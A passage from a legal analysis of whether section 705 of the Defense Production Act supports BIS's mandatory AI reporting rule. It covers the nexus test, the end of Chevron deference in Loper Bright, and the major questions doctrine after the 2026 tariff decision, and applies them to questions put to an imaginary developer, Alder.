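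| *Chamber of Commerce v. Napolitano* (2009) | required contractors to check electronically that new hires could lawfully work | upheld on a "reasonable and rational" explanation |

The fullest account of the test is in the D.C. Circuit's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979). President Jimmy Carter wanted to slow inflation, so he denied contracts worth more than $5 million to companies that ignored his voluntary wage and price standards. The program covered about $50 billion of government purchasing. Labor unions sued, and the trial judge ruled for them, noting that the government might have to reject the lowest bidder and pay more. The appeals court reversed, accepting Carter's view that the government would save money overall, partly because lower inflation would eventually reduce its own costs. The court found that the program had a "sufficiently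 close nexus" with economy and efficiency, but added that it was not writing the President "a blank check".

If a forecast about national inflation is enough to link wage limits to efficient purchasing, BIS should have little trouble linking a model's cybersecurity to the national defense. Section 705 also mentions reports, while the Procurement Act doesn't mention wage limits.

But these cases differ from the AI reports in ways that favor a challenger. A company could avoid Carter's standards by declining government work, and the D.C. Circuit stressed that nobody has a right to a government contract. The AI reports were compulsory for everyone above the thresholds, and an executive who willfully refused could go to prison. In *Liberty Mutual*, one of the government's losses, the insurers had no federal contracts of their own.

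The test is also easier to meet than the major questions doctrine. In *Chrysler*, the Supreme Court said that a statute need not specifically authorize a regulation, as long as a court can reasonably conclude that the statute contemplates it. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorization, so a link that would satisfy the *Kahn* court might not be enough. A report without an adequate link would fail under either standard.

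Mehra's two additional requirements are harder to find in the statute. Section 705 does not limit the President to tangible needs, and the Act's definition of critical infrastructure includes "cyber-based" systems. The President also does not have to wait for a specific threat before ordering a study, since whether an industry could support the national defense is partly a question about the future.

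### Three questions for Alder

Suppose BIS asks Alder, the imaginary developer, how it protects its model weights, what its red team learned about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and what the team learned about biased outputs.

The question about weights is the safest. Someone with access to the weights may be able to change or copy them, so officials would need the answer to decide whether the defense industry could safely use Alder's model, or whether to pay for better protection. The question satisfies both the challengers' reading of the Act and the government's because it concerns the reliability of a supply.

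Theft fits slightly less well, since Alder's own copy would still work after a spy took another. But an adversary with the same model could remove an advantage the American military was counting on. Mehra considers a very similar question and thinks courts would probably accept an order that made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries.

The cyberattack question requires more argument. If Alder's red team watched the model break into a copy of a water company's network without human help, BIS could ask about it on the government's reading because hostile states or criminals may soon have similar models, and officials must decide whether to invest in defenses. A more direct justification is that a model that finds software flaws is useful to the people who repair them. BIS noted that makers of cybersecurity software already use AI to detect and answer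 attacks faster. The test therefore measures something the military might want to buy. Asking for the result is close to literally assessing the industrial base's capabilities, which makes the cyberattack question easier to defend than one about biological weapons.

A challenger would say that BIS wanted the results because the model might be dangerous, not because it might be useful. The government could answer that the Act also covers danger to a water company, because Congress defined national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. But when BIS quoted the definition in the Federal Register, it left out the sentence about protecting critical infrastructure. Courts normally judge a regulation by the reasons the agency gave, so BIS should have corrected this mistake in a final rule.

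Even Mehra says the Act lets the President address cyberattacks on defense networks and critical infrastructure. The cyberattack question would probably pass the nexus test. It has a good but less certain chance of surviving the major questions doctrine, because a judge might want Congress to say more plainly that officials may study the dangers of an industry's products as well as their usefulness.

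BIS defined red-teaming to include the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", so it could have asked Alder about them, although its explanation of the proposed reporting rule did not list bias among the red-team subjects. A challenger would cite that definition together with the opening of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), where Biden named discrimination and bias among the harms of irresponsible AI use, alongside risks to national security.

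Much would depend on how BIS phrased the question. If Alder's model misunderstands soldiers with certain accents, it is unreliable in military use, and BIS could ask about that for the same reason it asks about other errors. A question about whether the model treats loan applicants differently by race would be much harder to link to any defense program.

The government could cite older cases about discrimination by contractors. In 1971 the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, upheld minority hiring goals for federally funded construction in Philadelphia, reasoning partly that excluding available workers raises the government's costs and delays its projects. In 1964 the same court had cited the Defense Production Act's declaration of policy to support a presidential order against discrimination, as the D.C. Circuit recalled in *Kahn*. But according to the Congressional Research Service,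 nobody in the 1964 case had challenged that order, so the court was not deciding whether it was lawful. Both cases also concerned how contractors treated their workers, not what a product does for customers who have no connection with the government.

A general question about bias would almost certainly fail if the court required clear authorization, and it might fail the nexus test too. Asking it could weaken BIS's defense of the other two questions, because a judge might take it as evidence that BIS wanted to supervise AI in general.

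### Old results and new tests

The red-team questions are written as if Alder has already run the tests. Section 705 lets the President obtain information, require reports and records, make inspections and take testimony, but it does not mention ordering a test. If BIS ordered one, the government could not point to statutory text naming that power, and would have to argue that the power to require a report includes the power to require whatever work the report depends on.

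That argument is reasonable for small tasks. A company answering an industrial-base survey may have to count its engineers or add up its research spending for the first time. The argument is much less convincing for a biological-weapons test that would take specialists weeks, and a judge looking for clear authorization would probably not accept it.

In its explanation of the proposed reporting rule, BIS wrote that it wanted the results of red-team testing that a company "has conducted". But the text of the rule covered a model's performance "in relevant AI red-team testing" and did not expressly limit this to tests the company had already chosen to run. BIS could have removed the doubt by putting "has conducted" in the rule itself.

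Mehra would let the President go further in one respect. The brief's list of lawful uses of the Act includes requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks. Some other power might support such an order, but section 705 does not let the President tell anyone how to train a model.

The version of the duty that is easiest to defend has a practical weakness, because a developer that never tests its model for dangerous abilities has no results to hand over. A more careful competitor would have more to report. BIS could still ask whether the developer had run such tests, and the developer would have to answer truthfully.

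## What did the end of Chevron deference change?

Several phrases in section 705 have more than one reasonable reading. From 1984 to 2024, an agency could ask a judge to accept its reasonable reading of such a statute, even if the judge preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, on June 28, 2024, about ten weeks before BIS announced its AI rule. BIS lost less than the timing suggests, because Chevron deference had so many exceptions that it might not have covered the AI reports anyway.

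### Chevron's two steps

The rule takes its name from a dispute over the Clean Air Act, which required permits for a new or modified "stationary source" of pollution. Under President Ronald Reagan, EPA let companies count an entire plant as one source, as if it stood under a bubble. A company could then add a polluting machine without a permit, provided the plant's total emissions did not rise. Mulvey and Pepson (2026), in *A New Age Dawns on First Street*, describe how the Supreme Court upheld the policy by asking two questions:

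1. Has Congress directly addressed the precise question? If it has, the agency and the court must both follow Congress.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, is the agency's reading permissible? If it is, the court must accept it, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

In *Chevron*, the Court reasoned that an agency has to make policy to run a program. It later presumed that Congress wants the agency to settle any ambiguity left in a statute. An agency could even reverse its reading under a new President and still receive deference. Federal courts cited *Chevron* more than 18,000 times (Moloney, 2025, *BIS Meets Loper Bright*).

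### The herring boats

The case that ended Chevron deference began with a 2020 rule for Atlantic herring boats. A fisheries law of 1976 lets the government require boats to carry observers, who collect data for managing the fishery. Congress made three groups pay for their observers: foreign vessels, boats in certain quota programs, and boats in the North Pacific. The law has no similar terms for Atlantic herring boats. The National Marine Fisheries Service nevertheless required their owners to hire observers for some trips, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could reduce an owner's annual returns by up to 20%.

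Two groups of fishing companies sued, and two appeals courts ruled for the government. The D.C. Circuit found that the law was not "wholly unambiguous" and accepted the agency's reading as reasonable. A dissenting judge thought Congress had exempted everyone else by naming the groups that had to pay.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held six to two that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute simply because the statute is ambiguous. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the majority opinion, and Kagan and Sotomayor dissented. Ketanji Brown Jackson took no part in the case but joined the dissent in its companion, which was decided six to three.

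Roberts relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies act and how courts review them. (The Defense Production Act has its own section 706, on injunctions.) In the 1946 Act, Congress told courts to "decide all relevant questions of law" and to be lenient about an agency's policy choices and findings of fact. It gave no instruction to be lenient on questions of law. Judges must therefore find the best reading of a statute themselves, and in Roberts's view no other reading is permissible. He added that many ambiguities are accidental, so they do not show that Congress wanted an agency to resolve them.

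Kagan argued that statutes sometimes leave a question unanswered, and that an expert agency should then answer it. Roberts answered that judges routinely resolve ambiguous statutes in cases that don't involve an agency. The justices had agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron, so they sent both cases back without deciding who had to pay the observers.

### What the government kept

Judges may still give weight to an agency's view. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), the weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned the view is, whether the agency has held it consistently, and whatever else makes it persuasive. The judge remains free to disagree, so "Skidmore respect" is a better name for this than the usual "Skidmore deference." Roberts wrote that an official reading may be especially useful if it dates from about the time Congress passed the law and has not changed since.

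Past decisions stand too. If a court upheld a particular agency action under Chevron, a challenger cannot reopen the question just because the court deferred. But a court can still strike down a regulation from the Chevron years in a new case. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation reported in October 2026 that the Eighth Circuit had refused to defer to the Federal Reserve and struck down its 21-cent cap on card swipe fees. BIS could not have used the protection for past decisions, because no court had upheld an AI reporting duty.

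Congress can also give officials discretion, which courts must respect. Roberts mentioned statutes that authorize an agency to define a term, to fill in the details of a program, or to act where "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency reasoned sensibly within them. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion", so it plainly delegates some discretion to the President.

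These words give the government limited protection. Roberts cited *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) for the point that "appropriate" leaves an agency flexibility, but EPA lost that case because it had refused to consider cost when it decided that regulating power plants was appropriate.

### Who interprets the statute and how clear it must be

*Loper Bright* requires courts to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The major questions doctrine requires a statute to be clear before the executive may use it for something very important. Judges had already stopped deferring to agencies on major questions, so *Loper Bright* changed only the ordinary cases.

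| Type of question | Before June 2024 | Since June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The government wins if its reading is permissible | The government wins if its reading is the best one |
| Major | The government needs clear authorization | The government needs clear authorization |

*Loper Bright* therefore helps a challenger only if the judge is not persuaded that the AI reports raise a major question. In that case it helps a good deal, because the government must still show that its reading of section 705 is better than the challenger's.

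On Barrett's account of the major questions doctrine, the two tests are nearly the same because courts use both to find the best reading of a statute, but on Gorsuch's account they remain very different.

### What a judge would decide about section 705

A judge would now decide what Congress meant by the "administration" of the Act, and whether monitoring the safety of AI models is part of it. The judge would also decide what counts as a study of the industrial base, and whether the power to obtain information includes the power to order a new test. BIS could argue for its answers but could not ask the judge to accept them merely because they were reasonable.

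The President's discretion covers how officials collect information for a purpose Congress has allowed. BIS could therefore have chosen its own reporting dates and thresholds, as long as it gave reasons and considered serious objections.

Skidmore respect would help BIS defend its ordinary survey questions, which have decades of practice behind them, but it would help less with standing reports on a product's dangers, which have no such history. Mulvey and Pepson think the Supreme Court now gives respect mainly to readings that are old and consistent. If they are right, BIS would get very little respect for its red-team questions. Both work for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which opposed the AI rule, and Mulvey represented the herring companies. Their account of Skidmore respect is narrower than Roberts's, because he also counted an agency's expertise.

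The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* focuses mainly on expertise. It argues that AI may be the field most affected, because judges who do not understand the technology will decide whether an agency's technical argument is persuasive. It recommends that Congress restore Chevron at least in part. This concern is weaker for section 705, because a judge can decide what "administration" means without knowing how a model works. But a judge would need technical help to decide whether a red-team result is evidence of a model's reliability. Roberts wrote that an agency's view may be especially informative on factual matters within its expertise, so BIS could still expect courts to consider its view on that question.

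### "Capabilities" under the old test and the new one

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer, refuses to hand over its red-team results on biological weapons. BIS relies on the sentence Congress added in 2003, which covers studies "assessing the capabilities" of the industrial base "to support the national defense". BIS reads "capabilities" to include anything the industry's products can do, harmful or useful, while Alder takes the word to mean what the industry can supply to the military.

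Under Chevron, the judge would first ask whether Congress had settled the point. Congress had not, since nobody in 2003 was thinking about the dangerous abilities of AI models. The judge would then ask whether BIS's reading was permissible. It probably was, because the Act defines national defense to include homeland security, and a country can hardly prepare for AI-assisted biological attacks without knowing what its own models can do. Alder would lose, even if the judge thought Alder's reading was better.

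Under *Loper Bright*, the judge has to choose between the readings, and the grammar favors Alder. The sentence covers only those capabilities of the industrial base that "support" the national defense, and a model's ability to help an amateur make a pathogen does not. BIS could reply that the same knowledge of biology might help the Army develop vaccines, so the test also measures a useful ability. That is a fair point about a general test of biological knowledge, but BIS wanted to know about weapons. Alder would probably win on this sentence, and BIS would have to argue instead that the results served the administration of the Act.

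The end of Chevron deference matters for questions where BIS's reading of the statute is reasonable but not the best. For other questions, the result may be the same. BIS should win under either test if it asks how Alder protects its model weights, and it could lose under either if it asks whether the model treats loan applicants differently by race.

### Would Chevron have covered the AI reports?

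That comparison assumes Chevron would have applied, which is doubtful. BIS could have benefited from Chevron only after persuading the judge that the AI reports did not raise a major question.

BIS would also have had to meet a procedural condition. Under *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), courts mostly reserved Chevron deference for readings that an agency had adopted through public comment or a formal hearing. The January 2024 survey, which contained the only AI questions BIS put to companies while Chevron lasted, probably did not qualify because BIS had not asked for public comment on it. BIS did ask for comment on the proposed reporting rule, but only after the Court had overruled Chevron.

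Section 705 makes it a crime to willfully refuse to answer, which raises another doubt about whether Chevron would have applied. Roberts admitted in *Loper Bright* that the Court had sent "mixed signals" about whether Chevron applied to statutes with criminal penalties. A company could have argued that an executive should not go to prison because of an agency interpretation that was not the best reading of the statute.

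It was also unclear whose reading of section 705 would have received deference under Chevron. Congress gave the section 705 power to the President, but the Court designed Chevron for agencies and never settled whether it covered a President's own interpretation of a statute. Some scholars of national security law wanted courts to defer even more strongly to the President in an emergency, while others thought Chevron should not apply to national security at all.

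BIS could have answered that it wrote the rule itself, under powers the President had delegated to it. But Presidents have delegated powers under the same part of the Act to other officials. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Homeland Security received such powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had refused to defer to an agency's reading of a statute the agency did not administer. Because several departments acted under the same statutory language, a judge might have doubted that BIS had any special claim to interpret it.

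The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. Lower courts still did so until *Loper Bright*, so BIS might have won there, but the Supreme Court would have been unlikely to uphold a ruling that depended on Chevron.

### Section 709 and the form of review

Roberts based his decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, which applies only in part to regulations under the Defense Production Act. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Public participation in rulemaking*, exempts "any regulation" under that Act from sections 551 to 559 of title 5, which govern how agencies make rules and hold hearings. The exemption does not cover the judicial review provisions in sections 701 to 706, so a court reviewing a final AI rule would have followed *Loper Bright*.

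Before 1992, the government would have had a better argument that the Administrative Procedure Act's command to courts to decide all questions of law did not apply. Section 709 of the Defense Production Act then excluded all "functions exercised" under that Act from every section of the APA but one. A judge could still have replied that courts were interpreting statutes for themselves long before the APA was passed in 1946.

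Section 709 replaces the general rules with its own. An agency must publish a regulation in the Federal Register, accept comments for at least 30 days and answer them in writing when it issues the final version. In urgent circumstances, it can issue a temporary regulation without these steps, but it must take comments before making the regulation final. BIS allowed the minimum 30 days for comments on the AI rule. A final rule that ignored OpenAI's or CCIA's objections would have violated section 709.

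The Administrative Procedure Act lets companies sue agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Act. A company would therefore have sued the Commerce Department or BIS. The judge would have interpreted section 705 and also asked whether the rule was "arbitrary" or "capricious", which mostly depends on whether BIS considered the relevant facts and explained its choices.

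The government could have tried to avoid review by citing an exception for decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. Courts read this exception narrowly, and after *Reich* the words "in his discretion" would probably not be enough to exempt the AI reports from review.

A company could also have refused to answer and waited for the government to ask a court for an order. The judge would then have had to interpret section 705 before enforcing it, regardless of what the Administrative Procedure Act provides.

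### Rulings since 2024

The Supreme Court has since applied the distinction between meaning and discretion in several cases. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), as Mulvey and Pepson point out, the justices wrote that courts generally review an agency's reading of a statute *de novo*, or afresh. The Court gave the agency much more latitude in deciding what the environmental study for a Utah railway should cover. BIS could cite that latitude to defend the detail in its questionnaires, but not to defend its reading of the Act.

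The Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. United States*, decided in May 2026, is less helpful to the government. Congress lets judges shorten a prison sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons" and directed the US Sentencing Commission to describe those reasons. In 2023 the commission decided that an unusually long sentence could count in some cases, partly because Congress had reduced the penalty for later offenders. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026), Barrett, writing for five justices, held that a change in the law that Congress had not applied to past sentences could not make a prisoner eligible for a shorter sentence, and that the commission's policy was invalid to that extent.

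Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson dissented. According to Oyez, a website on Supreme Court cases, they objected that Congress had expressly given the commission the power to define those words. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court’s Opinion in Rutherford* treats the decision as applying *Loper Bright* to the limits of delegated discretion.

*Rutherford* could help a challenger to the AI reports. If the Court will overrule a body that Congress told to define a term, it has even less reason to accept BIS's definition of "administration", which Congress never asked BIS or the President to define. The government could answer that the commission lost because its policy conflicted with Congress's decision to leave past sentences alone. Congress has made no comparable decision to keep AI test results from the government.

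In immigration, the executive has done better. The Court let the Trump administration end temporary protected status, which shelters people from countries in crisis, for Haitians and Syrians. The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court's 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) lists this as a "sweeping ruling" that tests judicial review. The ruling is a poor guide to section 705 because Congress barred courts from reviewing such determinations in the immigration statute, and section 705 has no similar bar.

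The administration had also won 20 of the 25 emergency cases that the Supreme Court had decided by the summer of 2025, on subjects from deportation to military service, according to *Summer 2026 Update* (Hickman, Pierce and Walker, 2026). The justices gave no reasons in some of these cases, so this record is weak evidence of how they would interpret a statute about industry surveys.

### Ripples or waves?

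On the day *Loper Bright* was decided, the law professor Kristen Eichensehr predicted in Just Security's *Foreign Affairs Deference After Chevron* that its effects on foreign relations and national security would be "more likely to be ripples than waves". She reasoned that courts had deferred to the executive in these fields for reasons that had little to do with Chevron, mainly its expertise and access to information. In a case about support for terrorist groups, for example, the Supreme Court had respected the government's conclusions because judges are poorly placed to collect evidence and draw inferences on the subject. Courts can still reason this way under Skidmore. Eichensehr also expected courts to treat many security statutes, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as delegations of discretion.

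Evan Ward, who heads an industrial-base division at the Pentagon, replied to her a year later in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (2025). He calls her analysis sound but thinks it does little to calm fears about the Defense Production Act. He doubts that a court would easily treat "a multibillion-dollar compulsory action against a major American company" as a matter of foreign relations or national security. He imagines a President who, in 2027, orders the largest defense contractors to build new weapons ahead of older ones and some foreign orders. Ward also asks whether the Commerce Department's existing regulations on priority orders still match what Congress meant, a question courts have had little occasion to decide. He is as worried about the lawsuits themselves as about their outcome.

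The AI reports fall between their examples. Like Ward's orders, they would have bound American companies at home, but they would have cost very little, and BIS justified them partly by the danger that foreign adversaries would steal or misuse the models. Eichensehr's forecast fits that kind of factual judgment well. If BIS told a judge that foreign spies were trying to steal model weights, the judge would almost certainly believe it.

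The forecast is less useful to BIS on what section 705 means. The terrorism case was about evidence, and expertise in national security does not make an official better at interpreting the word "administration". A President with wide discretion over when to use a statute can also lose in court over what it allows. That happened in Eichensehr's own example, when the Supreme Court held in the 2026 tariff decision that the emergency powers law does not let the President impose tariffs.

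Moloney is more optimistic about BIS and expects courts to keep upholding its broad national-security judgments when it restricts exports to foreign companies. But Congress expressly told officials to keep a list of foreign threats for that purpose and detailed which dangers export controls should address, while Section 705 has no comparable list of dangers.

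## Does the doctrine apply to the President and to national security?

The Supreme Court developed the major questions doctrine in cases about agencies such as EPA and OSHA. The AI reports began with an order from the President, issued under a statute about national defense, and the government could have argued that either fact made the doctrine inapplicable. The argument based on the President's role is now weak, but the one based on national security is still open because the justices disagreed about it in the February 2026 tariff decision.

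### The vaccine mandate for federal contractors

In September 2021 Biden ordered federal agencies to include a contract clause requiring contractors to follow COVID-19 safety rules. One rule required vaccination for anyone who worked on or in connection with a covered contract, or who shared a workplace with such a person, according to the appeals court opinion on FindLaw. Biden relied on the Procurement Act, the law at issue in *Kahn* and *Reich*.

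In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the vaccine mandate for federal contractors was probably unlawful. Judge Britt Grant wrote that a President's directive is valid only if the officials who carry it out have "the statutory authority that they are told to exercise". She found nothing in the Procurement Act that let every agency base every purchase on the health of contractors' workers, and she cited the major questions doctrine in support, according to Morrison Foerster's *Eleventh Circuit Narrows Scope of Nationwide Preliminary Injunction of Contractor Vax Mandate*. A Harvard Law Review comment, *Administrative Law — Major Questions Doctrine* (2023), observed that the court had extended the doctrine to powers that Congress gives the President, and that scholars had so far neglected the question of whether it applies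 to such powers.

The Fifth Circuit also applied the doctrine to the mandate. The Ninth Circuit refused to in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), reasoning that the doctrine guards against agencies that do not answer to voters and so does not cover a President, who does. Biden ended the mandate a few weeks later. The Ninth Circuit then vacated its opinion because the case was moot, so the opinion no longer binds any court.

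The Ninth Circuit's argument would have fit the AI reports awkwardly in any case, because a company would have challenged a questionnaire or regulation written by BIS, whose officials are unelected. The government could have answered that BIS was only carrying out Biden's order, but BIS had added a fourth subject to the questions on its own initiative.

Grant's point about subordinate officials would also have been less damaging to BIS than to the contractor mandate. BIS held the section 705 power by delegation from the President, so the dispute would have been about how far that power went.

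### Kavanaugh's view of national security

The other argument is that the major questions doctrine does not ordinarily apply to national security or foreign policy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made it in a separate opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), where he agreed with the Supreme Court's decision to uphold a program of fees that telephone companies pay to subsidize service for rural and poor customers.

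Kavanaugh reasoned that in national security, Congress usually wants to give the President "substantial authority and flexibility", so a judge who demands unusually clear words would misread what Congress meant. He would have courts read such statutes as written, so the President can still lose if the text is against him.

No other justice joined that opinion, and the outcome of the telephone case did not depend on it. The New Republic immediately pointed out that the opinion would help the Trump administration defend its tariffs, which were already being challenged in court.

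The scope of this exception is unclear. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, Kavanaugh joined the majority that applied the doctrine to the HEROES Act, a law for wars and national emergencies. He evidently thinks a statute that mentions war can still be domestic, at least when officials use it to cancel student loans.

### The emergency tariffs

The Supreme Court considered both arguments in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the President declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes mainly from abroad. He may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit various dealings in foreign-owned property, including its "importation".

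In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs to deal with both. The tariffs were 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico, 10% on most goods from China, and later at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

Small businesses and 12 states sued, and the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs. Roberts wrote for Gorsuch, Barrett, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson on the main points of statutory interpretation. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a tariff is a tax. The 1977 law lists nine things a President may do and never mentions tariffs or duties. Many statutes let officials "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word included a power to tax. The Securities and Exchange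 Commission, for example, may regulate the trading of securities but may not tax it. The government's reading would also have made part of the law unconstitutional, because the sentence it relied on also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax.

No earlier President had found such a power in the 1977 law, and all six also agreed that this was "strong evidence" against the power. A challenger to the AI reports can now cite a majority of the Court for the point that long disuse counts against the executive, even if the judge never mentions the major questions doctrine.

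### The three justices who relied on the doctrine

Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major questions doctrine. Roberts wrote there that more was at stake in the tariffs than in any of the Court's earlier major questions cases. The government had claimed that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion and could support international agreements worth $15 trillion. When Congress had let Presidents set tariffs before, it used words such as "duty" and imposed limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days.

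The government argued for an exception for emergency statutes because their purpose is to let the President respond to unforeseen events. Roberts answered that the Court had rejected nearly the same argument in *Nebraska*. He added that declared emergencies tend to last for years. Dozens declared under the 1977 law were still in force, including the first, declared more than four decades earlier during the Iranian hostage crisis.

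Roberts was more careful about foreign affairs. He accepted that a President has some independent constitutional powers there, and that Congress may well intend to give the President wide authority in many national security matters. But the government had conceded that a President has no power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Roberts therefore saw no reason to assume that Congress would delegate that power in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers" that affect foreign relations. That wording left room for an exception in a later case.

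Gorsuch went further toward defining an exception. In his concurrence he wrote that the doctrine does not apply when a President uses only his own constitutional powers, and may have less force when those powers overlap with Congress's. He gave the example of the military, which Congress raises and regulates but the President commands. He thought an exception for everything that touches foreign affairs would leave little of the doctrine, and noted that the Court had applied it to climate change and the pandemic, which were also global problems.

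He also answered the Ninth Circuit's argument about accountability, without mentioning that court. Agency officials report to an elected President, but Presidents want power too. If a court lets a President find a new power in an old law, Congress can hardly take it back, because he can veto any bill that tries.

Barrett wrote separately to continue her disagreement with Gorsuch. She said the Court had not yet adopted his stronger version of the doctrine, which she did not support.

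### Kagan, Jackson and ordinary interpretation

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the tariffs were unlawful even without the major questions doctrine. By her count, the 1977 law's nine verbs and eleven kinds of transaction produce 99 possible actions, and a power to impose tariffs would be the only one that raised revenue. She also noted that the eight Presidents who used the law between 1977 and 2024 turned to other statutes whenever they wanted tariffs.

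Jackson added that judges should consult congressional committee reports on a bill. The House and Senate reports on this bill described a power to control or freeze foreign property.

Gorsuch accused this group of inconsistency. In the cases on vaccines, evictions, power plants and student loans, Kagan and her colleagues had interpreted broad wording expansively, but now they read "regulate" narrowly, for reasons that looked to him much like the major questions doctrine. Kagan replied that she used the same method every time and that statutes differ. The dissenters had also changed sides, since all three had joined earlier decisions against Biden's programs. This makes it risky to predict a justice's vote on the AI reports from general principles alone.

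### The dissents

Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed a 10% tariff in 1971, and a court had upheld it under an older law with the same words. Congress repeated those words in the 1977 law. Kavanaugh found it odd that a President could use that law to ban all Chinese goods but not to impose even a one-dollar tariff on them.

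He agreed that the tariffs were of major significance but thought Congress had authorized them clearly enough. He wrote that clear authorization does not require "magic words" and cited *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Court let the government require vaccination of millions of health care workers. The statute in that case referred only to safety requirements, not to vaccines.

Kavanaugh's alternative argument was that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs at all. He relied partly on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court allowed the military to detain an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban. Congress had authorized "necessary and appropriate force" after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but had not mentioned detention. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no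 statute specifically allowed it. Kavanaugh thought both cases would almost certainly have been decided differently under the major questions doctrine. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, agreed that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs.

Gorsuch, by contrast, thought the two cases involved overlapping powers, while the tariffs did not. He reasoned that detaining enemy fighters is part of waging war, which the President commands, and that the Court in 1981 thought Presidents had some independent power to settle claims with other countries.

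Thomas added his own theory that Congress may not delegate its "core" power to make rules that determine when people lose life, liberty or property, but may delegate power over foreign trade, which he considers a privilege. This would not necessarily help BIS, because a domestic duty to report, with prison for those who refuse, is closer to that core power than a tariff is. The government could answer that Congress itself made refusal a crime in section 705.

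### What binds other courts

Lower courts must follow the holding that the 1977 law does not authorize tariffs, and the statutory reasoning that six justices joined. Only three justices supported the part about the major questions doctrine, so it is a plurality's view and not binding. That part includes the rejection of an exception for emergency statutes, although *Nebraska*, which is binding, supports the same conclusion.

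In a footnote, Kavanaugh doubted that the plurality's reasoning would control future cases under *Marks v. United States* (1977). Under *Marks*, when no single rationale has a majority, lower courts generally look for the narrowest ground on which the winning justices agreed. By his count, six justices would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, counting the three dissenters and the three justices in Kagan's group, who do not accept it in any context. He called the question open.

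His count is right but easy to misread, because Kagan's group did not endorse a special rule for foreign affairs and voted against the President. All three dissenters accept the doctrine for domestic statutes, and Kavanaugh describes himself as a strong proponent of it. If a domestic statute were at issue, six justices would apply the doctrine in some form, and *West Virginia* would bind every lower court. Much therefore depends on whether the AI reports count as domestic regulation or national security.

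There is less doubt that the doctrine applies to the President than that it applies to national security. The plurality applied it directly to him. Kavanaugh gave two reasons why it should not defeat the tariffs, and neither was that Presidents are exempt.

### How each group might read section 705

No justice has said anything about AI reporting, so what follows is inference from their opinions.

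The tariffs at least applied to foreign goods, while the reporting requirement applied to American companies' domestic work. A judge who accepted BIS's military explanation could still treat the requirement as a matter of national security, while one who gave more weight to Buchanan's remark about safety before public release could treat it as product regulation.

Gorsuch's narrower exception would probably not cover the reports. A President can order soldiers and officials to collect intelligence, but he needs a statute to make a private company answer questions. The Court took a similar view in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurrence, which both sides quoted in the tariff case, that commanding the armed forces does not make a President the commander of the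 nation's industries.

Gorsuch's concurrence also discusses old English cases that a challenger could cite. In *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), a minister had ordered the seizure of an author's papers, and the judge said that such a power should be as clear as it is extensive. In a 1786 case, a company of knife makers had searched its members' workshops for defective cutlery and seized some forks. The court held that Parliament had not expressly given the company the power to confiscate goods. These cases suggest that looking into private business can itself be an extraordinary power. But section 705 expressly mentions reports, records and inspections, which is the kind of authority the minister and the knife makers lacked.

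Roberts and Barrett would first ask whether the reports were a major matter. The burden is perhaps $1 million a year, far less than $4 trillion. If they decided the reports were not major, the government would only need to show that its reading of the statute was the best one. If they decided the reports were major, Barrett would accept less obvious signs of authorization than Gorsuch, and could count the long history of surveys and the sentence that Congress added in 2003 as such signs.

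Kagan's method helps the government defend BIS's use of a reporting requirement. In the 1977 law, a power to tax had nothing in common with the 98 other powers listed. In section 705, the power to require reports is listed with powers to obtain information, inspect records and take testimony, which are all ways to learn facts. An order to run a new biological-weapons test would not fit among them. Her method helps the government less on the question of the reports' purpose, because she also asks how a provision fits the rest of the statute, and the Act contains no program for judging whether AI products are safe.

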